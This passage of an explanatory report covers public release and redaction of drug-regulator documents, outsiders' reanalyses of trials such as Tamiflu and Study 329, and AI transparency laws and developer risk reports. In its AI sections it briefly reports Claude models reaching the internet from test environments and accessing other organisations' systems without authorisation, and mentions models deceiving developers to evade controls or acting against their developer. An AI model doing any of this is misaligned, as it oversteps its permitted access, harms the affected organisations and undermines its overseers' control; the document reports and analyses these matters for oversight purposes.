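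The petition also warns that bad publicity could scare off the investors a company needs to fix a promising drug. This could happen, but secrecy would protect weak drugs as well as promising ones, and an investor who reads the whole letter can at least see whether the FDA has described a way forward.

### Combining openness with notice

The best proposals so far come from a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences* by Gabriela Lenarczyk of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues, which Craven describes. Under these proposals, the FDA would keep the letters public but borrow some of EMA's methods. It would commit to a deadline for posting each letter, keep a log of updates, set standards for redaction, and write a short neutral summary whenever the redactions left a letter unreadable.

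They would also give companies notice, as the petition demands, but with a greater burden of proof.

| | FDA practice since September 2025 | The petition | Lenarczyk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes redactions? | The FDA alone | The FDA, and the company can object | The company, by page and line |
| Who has to give reasons? | Nobody | The FDA, if it overrides an objection | The company, for each passage |
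| Who decides? | The FDA | The FDA, unless a court intervenes | The FDA |
| When does the letter appear? | "Promptly" | After the company has had ten days to object | By a fixed deadline |

Kroetsch fears that companies with a say in redaction would fight hardest to hide the FDA's advice, which is the most valuable part. EMA's experience with Policy 0070 suggests that he is right about what companies will ask for, but that an agency can refuse most of these requests if companies have to justify each one. Without that requirement, giving companies notice could in effect give them a veto, because an overworked official would find it easier to accept a redaction than to argue about it.

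Notice would not in itself save the FDA any work. Dickos and Butler point out that under the petition's scheme, the agency would still have to propose the redactions and then also discuss them with the company. Lenarczyk's version would have the company propose the redactions, which would at least ease the staff shortage that stopped Gottlieb.

Publishing older letters would take more effort. The FDA has promised to release batches of letters on withdrawn and abandoned applications, and Lenarczyk and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot on the most important original applications. Many of the applicants will have moved on to other drugs or closed, so some of the letters should no longer contain much that a competitor could use. But a company planning a similar trial today could still learn from them that someone has already tried it and why the FDA was not convinced.

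## Have outsiders overturned official conclusions with released documents?

Outsiders have used released documents to show that several well-known drugs helped patients less, or harmed them more, than doctors believed, but they have seldom persuaded a regulator to change its decision. In five of the best-known cases, regulators restricted only one drug, the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, after outsiders published their findings, and the FDA later lifted most of its restrictions.

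### The evidence behind the Tamiflu stockpiles

Tamiflu is Roche's brand name for oseltamivir, a flu drug that governments bought in bulk in case of a pandemic. The United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth before the 2009 swine flu outbreak. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) reports that the US health department believed the drug would cut hospital admissions and save lives. It also reports that EMA, Australia's drug regulator and the advisers to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) all accepted that the drug reduced the complications of flu.

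Most, and perhaps all, of these claims traced back to a single 2003 article, in which Kaiser and colleagues pooled ten trials that Roche had run in the late 1990s. The FDA knew of these trials but disagreed with the claims. It approved Tamiflu in 1999 but concluded that nobody had shown that the drug reduced complications, and it made Roche state this on the label. It also cited the company for breaking the law by claiming otherwise. But the FDA never challenged the CDC or the health department, which were making far more ambitious claims. American officials were therefore buying the drug for a benefit that, according to its label, had not been shown.

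In July 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, wrote to Cochrane about its 2008 review of Tamiflu. *Complications* (Cohen, 2009) quotes the letter. Hayashi had noticed that Cochrane took its finding on complications from a 2003 article instead of doing its own analysis. Four of the article's authors worked for Roche and another was a paid consultant to the company. Only two of the ten trials the article used had appeared as full journal articles. The other eight were available only as conference papers, abstracts or "data on file" at Roche, and Hayashi suspected that they accounted for most of the effect.

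According to the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, its investigation with Channel 4 News found that ghostwriters had worked on some of the trials, that lead authors couldn't provide the raw data, and that the largest treatment trial had appeared only as an abstract.

### Four years of requests

Cochrane's reviewers asked Roche for the data. In October 2009 the company declined because it had already given another group access for a similar analysis. It also offered a contract that would have required the reviewers to keep all the data confidential and hide the contract's existence. The reviewers refused to sign because readers couldn't have checked the resulting review.

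That December, after the reviewers had raised their doubts in the *BMJ*, Roche promised to release "full study reports" on the ten trials within days. It sent about 3,200 pages, which were only part of the reports and didn't include the trial protocols. Over the next year and a half, it gave several reasons for not sending more. It questioned the reviewers' independence, told them they already had everything they needed, and finally argued that examining medicines in detail was the regulators' job.

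Some of Roche's complaints were reasonable. The reviewers had copied journalists into their correspondence, which would make most companies wary. Roche also wanted to see their analysis plan before sending reports on further trials. Doshi and colleagues thought this was fair and sent the plan in December 2010, but they still didn't get the reports.

They had more success with EMA, which had recently stopped treating trial data as commercially confidential and released tens of thousands of pages in 2011. But for at least 15 Tamiflu trials EMA didn't have the full study reports, apparently because it had never asked Roche for them. It therefore couldn't release the missing parts, and had presumably judged the drug without them.

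The reviewers received the full reports only in late 2013. According to MDedge, a medical news site, this took a four-year campaign in which the *BMJ*'s editors joined the reviewers in pressuring Roche.

### What the study reports revealed

In April 2014 the reviewers published their full results in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) and a shorter article, *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), in the *BMJ*. They had obtained 107 study reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza, and analysed 20 placebo-controlled trials of Tamiflu with 9,623 participants.

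In adults who took Tamiflu, symptoms first eased 16.8 hours sooner, after 6.3 days instead of 7. The drug made no detectable difference to hospital admissions. For every 28 adults treated, one extra person felt nauseous, and for every 22, one extra vomited. People who took the drug to prevent flu were 55% less likely to develop symptoms, but the reviewers found no evidence that it stopped them from passing on the virus. In these prevention trials, there was roughly one extra psychiatric problem for every 94 people who took it.

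On pneumonia, the reports were useful mainly for showing how the trials had measured it. Tamiflu seemed to prevent one case for every 100 adults treated, and a reader who had only the total number of cases would have had no reason to doubt that result. But no trial had defined pneumonia, and none of the reports on treatment recorded an X-ray or laboratory test confirming it. Most of the trials relied on patients telling an investigator about any other illness they had. In the five trials that used a more detailed form for diagnosing pneumonia, the effect was not statistically significant.

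The reports also revealed serious side effects in trials whose published articles mentioned none. As the reviewers moved from journal articles to fuller documents, they rated the same trials as more prone to bias. This suggests that reviews based only on journal articles may be too favorable.

Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the trials "do not settle the question" of complications, a more modest result than some headlines implied. They showed that the evidence for a major public purchase was inadequate, but did not prove that the drug failed to prevent pneumonia.

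### A second analysis of the same trials

Roche told Outsourcing-Pharma (*Tamiflu spat*, 2014) that the review contained significant errors. It complained that the reviewers had asked for individual patient data from 77 trials and then used only the summary tables from 20 study reports. This was a reasonable criticism of the method, because researchers can regroup patients with individual data in ways that summary tables don't allow.

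*Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson, Whitley and colleagues, 2015) analysed data supplied by Roche. Roche also paid for the study through a foundation, as CEBM (2015) noted, but neither Roche nor the foundation had any role in the analysis.

| | Cochrane, 2014 | Dobson and colleagues, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Clinical study reports | Data on individual patients |
| Trials | 20, of treatment and prevention | 9, of treatment in adults |
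| Symptoms shortened, all patients | 16.8 hours | 17.8 hours |
| Symptoms shortened, confirmed flu only | Not the main analysis | 25.2 hours |
| Complications | Pneumonia 1 percentage point lower, but unverified | Chest complications needing antibiotics: 4.9% on Tamiflu, 8.7% on placebo (confirmed flu) |
| Hospital admissions | No significant difference | 0.6% on Tamiflu, 1.7% on placebo (confirmed flu) |
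| Extra patients with nausea | 3.7 in 100 | 3.7 in 100 |
| Extra patients who vomited | 4.6 in 100 | 4.7 in 100 |

The two teams agreed on more than the public argument suggested. Their estimates for symptoms in all patients are about an hour apart, and those for nausea and vomiting are almost identical. They disagreed about complications and hospital admissions, probably in large part because Dobson and colleagues counted these among patients with confirmed flu.

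Looking only at infected patients makes biological sense, since a drug against the flu virus can't help somebody with a different infection. But a doctor who prescribes without a test will also treat people who don't have flu, so the result in all patients is more useful to that doctor.

Comparing only the infected patients also creates a statistical problem. A trial assigns patients to the drug or the placebo at random, so the two groups should be alike at the start. The infected patients in each group should also be alike, but only if the drug doesn't affect who appears to be infected. Jefferson and colleagues found that adults on Tamiflu were about 8% less likely to show a fourfold rise in antibodies, which trials commonly treat as a sign of infection. Some infected patients on Tamiflu may therefore have been left out of the comparison, and nobody can be sure whether they were sicker than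 the rest.

Neither team could have found this disagreement in the 2003 article. The two sides still disagreed after the files were released, but they could now argue about definitions and patient groups that other scientists could examine.

### Official reactions and later evidence

Health authorities mostly didn't change their advice, according to a timeline by CEBM, an Oxford research centre directed by Carl Heneghan, one of the reviewers. The CDC kept recommending Tamiflu. NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to use, thought the review was unlikely to change its recommendations. A New Zealand medicines safety committee rejected the findings. England's chief medical officer told members of parliament that the evidence didn't apply to a pandemic, and would have bought the stockpile again.

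The authorities did have an argument, because most people in the trials were healthy adults with mild flu, and the trials were too small to show what the drug does for severely ill patients. Nature's *Tamiflu report comes under fire* mentioned an observational study of 30,000 hospital patients during the 2009–10 pandemic, which found that drugs of this type reduced deaths by 25%. Cochrane had left such studies out because it considered them unreliable. In an observational study, doctors choose who gets the drug, and they may choose patients who were more likely to survive anyway. Mark Jones, one of the Cochrane reviewers, also criticised the statistical methods of a study that had concluded that Tamiflu saved lives.

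Later trials have mostly supported the sceptics on ordinary flu. *Antiviral Medications for Treatment of Nonsevere Influenza* (2025) combined 73 trials of flu drugs with 34,332 participants. It found with high certainty that oseltamivir had little or no effect on hospital admissions, even for high-risk patients. The drug probably made no important difference to how long symptoms lasted. The World Health Organization now recommends baloxavir instead for high-risk patients who are not yet severely ill. It still recommends oseltamivir for severe flu, but only conditionally, according to the *Summary of WHO clinical practice guidelines for influenza* (2026).

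It is still unclear whether oseltamivir helps or harms severely ill patients. In June 2026, investigators from REMAP-CAP, a large trial in intensive care units, presented results suggesting that the drug might harm critically ill patients, according to *Does oseltamivir harm critically ill patients?*, an episode of the infectious disease podcast Communicable. But CIDRAP's *Oseltamivir cuts risk of flu-related ICU admission, shortens hospital stays in kids* reports an observational study that linked the drug to a 31% lower risk of intensive care in children. The 2014 reviewers couldn't have settled this from the released files, because Roche's trials had hardly studied such patients.

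### Antidepressants in the FDA's files

A company seeking approval for a drug has to report all of its mid- and late-stage trials to the FDA, but it doesn't have to publish them all in journals. Erick Turner and colleagues used this difference to measure how much journal articles overstated the benefits of antidepressants. They took the trial results from the medical and statistical reviews in the FDA's approval packages, then looked for the matching articles.

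Their first study, published in 2008, covered 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of these, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. Only 11% of the negative trials were published in a way that agreed with the FDA's judgement. The rest were either unpublished or published as if their results were positive.

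Journal articles made the antidepressants look better than they were. The average benefit over placebo was 0.31 standard deviations based on the FDA's reviews, but 0.41 in the journals, about a third larger. Standard deviations are a common unit for comparing trials that use different depression scales. The drugs still beat placebo, so the correction did not necessarily undermine the FDA's approvals, but doctors who relied on journals expected too much from the drugs.

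Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer drugs, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones. The exaggeration fell from 0.10 to 0.05. It disappeared when they counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved, but these tend to be the doses that did well in trials, so this comparison leaves out many of the failures.

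Two of the remaining cases show that an accurate article can still mislead. Two trials of desvenlafaxine had each failed. The company published them only as a pooled analysis, which used a different method for patients who had dropped out and produced a significant result. The article highlighted that result in its abstract but did not report the two failures until the fifth page of the results. For another drug, vilazodone, five negative trials were never published in a journal, and the published benefit was 0.28 instead of 0.16.

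The FDA's files have gaps too. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* used FDA reviews of six antidepressants, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The released files left out the average improvement for nine trials that the FDA considered well run but that had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found the figures for four of them on a website belonging to GlaxoSmithKline, which made one of the drugs. Ignoring the missing trials would have repeated some of the bias the researchers were trying to correct.

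### Reboxetine and the missing patients

IQWiG, a German institute that assesses the benefits of medicines, ran into a similar problem with Pfizer's antidepressant reboxetine. At least 4,600 patients had taken part in 16 trials of the drug, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. Pfizer refused to provide its unpublished data, so IQWiG could analyse data from only about 1,600 patients. In its preliminary report, IQWiG declined to say whether the drug helped.

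After heavy publicity, Pfizer handed over most of the study reports. IQWiG's final report in 2009 found no proof of a benefit from reboxetine. IQWiG doesn't license drugs, so its conclusion didn't take reboxetine off the market. But unlike Cochrane, IQWiG could publicly refuse to credit a drug with a benefit until the company supplied the evidence.

IQWiG also checked how completely each type of document reported 12 items that a reviewer needs, such as how the trial assigned patients to groups and which side effects occurred. According to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, clinical study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, compared with 51% for entries in trial registers and 46% for journal articles. However, IQWiG had clinical study reports for only 101 of the 268 studies it was assessing.

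### Rosiglitazone and the company's own website

In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK, alleging that it had hidden unfavourable results about its antidepressant paroxetine. The same year, GSK agreed to post details of all its clinical trials online. Researchers then used those details to study GSK's diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia).

In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined summary results from 42 trials, many of them unpublished, with 27,847 patients in total. They found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone than on the comparison treatments. No single trial had been large enough or designed to show this, so the danger became visible only in the combined results. *Thiazolidinediones* reports that within months an FDA advisory panel voted 20–3 that the drug increased the risk. In 2010 the EMA suspended the drug and the FDA restricted it.

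The evidence in this case was weaker than the headline figure suggested, even though it looks like the clearest victory for outsiders. Heart attacks were rare in these trials, and when events are few, the result can depend heavily on the statistical method. According to *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant when other researchers applied different corrections, some of them arguably more suitable.

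GSK's large trial, RECORD, reported in 2009 that rosiglitazone did not increase heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths. Critics doubted that result, so the FDA asked for an independent review of the patients' records. The Duke Clinical Research Institute carried it out and confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. The FDA removed most of its restrictions on the drug in 2013. The 2007 analysis was still worth publishing, since GSK's and the FDA's own pooled analyses had pointed the same way and patients had other drugs available. But a regulator can also make a mistake by treating an outside reanalysis as final.

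### Study 329 and the patients' records

Study 329 tested paroxetine in 275 adolescents with depression, and a 2001 article on the trial presented the drug as safe and effective. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that court documents later showed that a medical communications company had drafted the article from a summary of the manufacturer's final report. The documents also showed that the manufacturer sent the article to doctors who prescribed paroxetine to adolescents, a use that had no official approval.

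*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial from the original data. MDedge reported that scores on a standard depression scale fell by an average of 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on the older antidepressant imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

For side effects, the reanalysts also went back to the forms on which doctors had recorded each patient's condition during the trial. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, they judged some events listed under mild labels such as "mood lability" to be cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. No summary table could have revealed this error, because somebody had misclassified the events before counting them.

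The team had access to these forms for only 34% of the patients, so it may have missed other misclassified events. Reclassifying events also takes judgement, and Jon Jureidini, one of the reanalysts, had published criticism of the 2001 article years earlier. That isn't a reason to dismiss the result, but it would be better if people with no stake in the dispute had classified the events too. British and American regulators acted without the reanalysis, warning against giving paroxetine to under-18s in 2003.

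### Which documents exposed the problem?

| Case | Documents that exposed it | Time taken | Did a regulator change its decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamiflu | Clinical study reports | 4 years to get them; 11 years after the 2003 article | No immediate change; the FDA had been sceptical since 1999 |
| Antidepressants | FDA reviewers' reports | About 20 years after the first of the drugs was approved | No; the FDA had already seen the trials |
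| Reboxetine | Clinical study reports | Between the draft and final versions of one assessment | No; IQWiG, which doesn't license drugs, changed its conclusion |
| Rosiglitazone | Summaries of trial results on the company's website | 8 years after US approval; 3 more until regulators acted | Yes, in Europe and the US, but the FDA later relaxed its restrictions |
| Study 329 | Patients' records and data | 14 years after the 2001 article | No; regulators had already issued warnings |

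Summaries were enough to find a rare danger spread over many trials, as long as the company posted a summary of every trial. The FDA's reviews revealed trials that had never been published. Reviewers needed the study reports to find out that the Tamiflu trials hadn't defined pneumonia, and needed patients' records to find misclassified suicidal behaviour. An outsider with only a regulator's public summary would have struggled to find any of these problems.

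### How often does anyone check?

A released file may go unread. In 2012 Doshi and colleagues knew of only three other independent groups that had based a review wholly or mostly on study reports and other regulatory documents. They thought that few researchers had heard of study reports, and that those who had were put off by their length and the difficulty of getting them. EMA's policy of publishing the reports has since removed much of that difficulty, but a skilled person still needs weeks to examine a report of several thousand pages.

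Data on individual patients are harder to get. Many medical journals ask researchers to state whether they plan to share them, but Naudet, in *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing*, warns that these plans don't ensure sharing and that researchers often carry them out poorly.

The famous cases are also a biased sample, because a reanalysis that confirms the official result rarely makes the news. While assessing reboxetine, IQWiG also obtained missing reports on another antidepressant, mirtazapine, but they didn't change its conclusion about that drug's effects. The Duke review of RECORD likewise confirmed what GSK had reported. Neither these two confirmations nor the five famous cases show how often official conclusions are wrong. To estimate that, researchers would need to reanalyse a random sample of approved drugs.

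Outsiders can also repeat mistakes. Cochrane, one of the most respected reviewers of medical evidence, passed on the claim about Tamiflu and complications in its 2008 review, until a paediatrician asked where it came from. Errors can also persist for years. In August 2026, *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) was still examining how much historical trials with serious data problems influenced estimates of what works for teenagers.

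Some of the worst failures came to light by means other than released documents. Doshi and colleagues point out that an employee of the manufacturer exposed the illegal marketing of the epilepsy drug gabapentin, for which Pfizer agreed in 2004 to pay a $240 million criminal fine. The painkiller Vioxx was withdrawn after a new trial of whether it prevented growths in the colon showed that it increased the risk of heart disease. Study reports played only an indirect part in that case, and reading the old files more carefully would not have replaced the new trial. Similarly, the Tamiflu files couldn't show what the drug does in intensive care.

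## What do AI laws require developers to publish, and what may they redact?

California requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, along with a summary of the risks they found in each new model. They can redact these documents if they explain the redactions, but no official has to compare the public version with the original. In the European Union, a regulator receives the full report, and the public may get a summary or nothing. The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't require them to publish what their outside auditors find.

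Unlike drug and nuclear regulations, these rules don't require a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so no official has to explain in writing why the evidence was good enough. Often the only public argument for the release comes from the developer.

### California's two documents

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

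The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

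The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses third parties to assess both. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, so outsiders can see when a company loosens its rules.

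The second document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases each new model. A smaller developer only has to give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved, though it doesn't have to publish what they concluded.

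Outsiders can learn most by reading the framework and the transparency report together. Suppose a company promises in its framework to release a model capable of helping with a biological attack only after adding a filter that blocks such requests. If the transparency report describes a model with that capability and researchers find no filter, they can point to a specific broken promise. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty.

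This also gives companies a reason to promise less. The law doesn't set a minimum safeguard, and a developer that commits to "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to catch breaking its commitment than one that names a specific filter.

The report can also come too late for anyone to object before the release, because developers may publish it when they release the model.

### Redactions and omissions

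A developer may redact what is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and the developer must keep the unredacted text for five years.

The duty to explain redactions is an advantage over EMA's system for trial reports, where the agency does not publish companies' justifications. A developer could write, for example, that it had removed the questions from two biology tests because they would help someone make a pathogen, and that the model had failed both tests. Readers would still learn what the company tested and what it found. But the law doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be, so another developer might write only that it had removed some results "for public safety".

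A more serious weakness is that the developer doesn't have to send the unredacted version to anyone. The state's attorney general could presumably obtain it in an investigation, which would explain the five-year rule, but would first need a reason to investigate. AI developers may well try to keep too much secret, as drug companies did under Policy 0070, but nobody in California would routinely check their redactions as EMA does.

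Developers can withhold information more easily by leaving it out of the summary than by redacting it. Suppose a company runs five tests of whether its model can break into computer networks, and the model does alarmingly well on one. The company could describe only the other four. Because it redacted nothing, it would have no redaction to explain, and readers would not know that a test was missing.

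The law offers some protection against this by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A summary that omitted the one alarming result might well break that rule. However, the ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company could argue that the fifth test was badly designed, and an outsider who had never heard of the test couldn't dispute that.

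The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest of the large developers. Only the attorney general can sue. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that made a false statement would break the law without facing it.

Outsiders may not know whether a model is covered, because developers don't always disclose how much computing power they used. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether people other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

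### Models that stay inside the company

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. Internal use doesn't trigger this requirement, and neither does sharing a model mainly for evaluation. If a company decides that a model is too dangerous to sell but keeps using it for research, it doesn't have to publish a report on the model or announce that it delayed or cancelled the release. The public record can therefore have the same gap as the FDA's did when the agency kept its rejection letters secret.

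A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The state legislature exempted these summaries from the public records law because they might contain information that could threaten public safety. That is a good reason to withhold some passages, but the exemption covers the whole document. The NRC once withheld nearly everything about the naval fuel plant at Erwin on similar grounds, but later switched to redacting individual passages.

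Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, and these reports are confidential too. To count, an incident mostly has to involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, though the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. If nobody was hurt, such cases probably don't meet the definition, so the public depends on companies to disclose them voluntarily.

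Employees may be the best check on what a company withholds. A developer can't forbid the staff who handle these risks from telling the attorney general that it has broken the law, or retaliate against them if they do. An employee who had read both the original and the redacted version of a document could report a misleading redaction. The public wouldn't see that report, but the attorney general would have a reason to ask for the original.

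### New York's law from January 2027

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that bring the act closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, it applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. That should include nearly every major model.

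The law firm Davis Polk says New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. According to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

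New York has given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This is the most promising difference from California's law. The redaction rules will probably resemble California's at first, since the amendments were meant to align the two laws. But the department already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff are used to reading confidential files. If its powers allow it, the new office could ask developers for unredacted copies and check a sample of the redactions.

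The federal government could still challenge both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

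### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act requires these developers to assess and reduce the risks, but not to publish the assessment.

The details are in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show another way that it complies with the EU AI Act.

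A company that signs must give a safety and security report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company can't redact this copy unless national security law requires it to. Like a safety case, the report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can see what the model did.

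Outside researchers may never get the same material. The company has to publish a summarised version only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it is exempt if its model is at least as safe as certain models already on the market. It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike SB 53, the code doesn't require the company to describe or justify what it removed.

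European officials can therefore see much more than Californian officials, though the European public may see less than Californians do. The AI Office could compare a public summary with the full report and object if the summary was misleading. But the code doesn't require the office to approve the summary before publication, or to publish its own assessment as EMA does for a medicine.

An outsider could also ask the Commission for the full report under the access law that covers EMA's files. The Commission might well refuse, since the AI Act has its own confidentiality provisions. It could also try to claim a general presumption of confidentiality for all such reports, which the Court of Justice did not exclude in its Translarna judgment.

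The Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026 for breaking the Act or for giving it misleading information in response to a request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no specific penalty for a misleading public summary, although such a summary might help to show that the developer had broken its other duties.

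### Will the White House auditors' findings be public?

In the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI agreed to four layers of oversight for their most capable models. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check it too, and has an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

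The auditors report to the board committee. webindia123's account of the text, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), doesn't mention any duty to publish their findings, or even a summary. The companies declared that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but without published findings, the public would have to base that confidence only on the fact that an audit had happened.

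On 3 December the White House published the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

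Of these, only the roadmap clearly has to result in something outsiders can read. The companies also haven't agreed on when the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

The accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that audits safety controls it helped a company design. The firm could also agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers might mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements for auditors, but the concern is reasonable.

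SB 53 may make the accord slightly stronger than it looks. If an auditor reported serious failures in a company's biosecurity controls and the company announced that the auditor had found them sound, California could probably treat the announcement as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The company could avoid this by publishing nothing about the audit.

The federal government has also been secretive about its own standards. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked the White House in September to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, partly because Congress was considering its own rules. Without the framework, outsiders can't judge whether a government review of a model was demanding. The Department of Energy created the same problem when it shared new reactor safety rules with companies before making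 them public.

### How the rules compare

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (Code of Practice) | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Signed September 2026; voluntary |
| Who receives the full file? | Nobody automatically; the state gets summaries on internal use | May depend on the new office's rules | The AI Office | The auditors report to a committee of the company's board |
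| Who checks the redactions? | Nobody routinely | May depend on the new office's rules | The AI Office can, but doesn't have to | No public version required |
| Must the company disclose a cancelled or delayed release? | No | Probably not | Not to the public | No |
| Penalty for a misleading public version | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Probably up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None specifically; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaking the Act | None |

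### Early evidence on enforcement

Companies have begun to publish the required documents, but it is too early to know how firmly anyone will enforce the rules. As of December 2026, New York's law is not yet in force, the accord's first deadline has not passed, and the Commission has had the power to fine developers for only four months.

California should provide the first official figures. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. Both must anonymise and aggregate the information, so readers may learn how many employees raised concerns but not which company they worked for. Neither report has to cover redactions. Even a count of the attorney general's requests to developers for unredacted documents would give outsiders some idea of whether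 anyone was checking the redactions.

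## What do frontier AI developers publish and withhold now?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes long risk reports with some passages removed and lets METR, an outside evaluator, read the private versions. OpenAI, Google and Meta have also shown METR confidential material, but METR has published much less about their arguments than about Anthropic's. In October 2025, METR called Anthropic's redactions small and justified. In November 2026, METR published an assessment without most of the evidence it had found most informative, which Anthropic had removed.

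METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It can't stop a company from releasing a model, so its influence depends on what it can see and what it may publish.

### Anthropic's risk reports

In the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own against the company's wishes was very low but not negligible. Anthropic treated the pilot as practice for duties it might take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risk. It released two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

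Anthropic published further reports in February and August 2026. The August report is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured much like a safety case. The part on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, depends on eight numbered claims, several of which are subdivided. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, for example if the models have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes. A critic can therefore challenge a particular claim instead of the report as a whole.

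The August report's account of changes to Anthropic's policy since the previous report includes a section headed "Redaction scope and transparency". Two months later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gave its general reasons for withholding information relevant to its safety work: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company instead gives evaluators "deep access" and has them publish evidence and conclusions about the risks.

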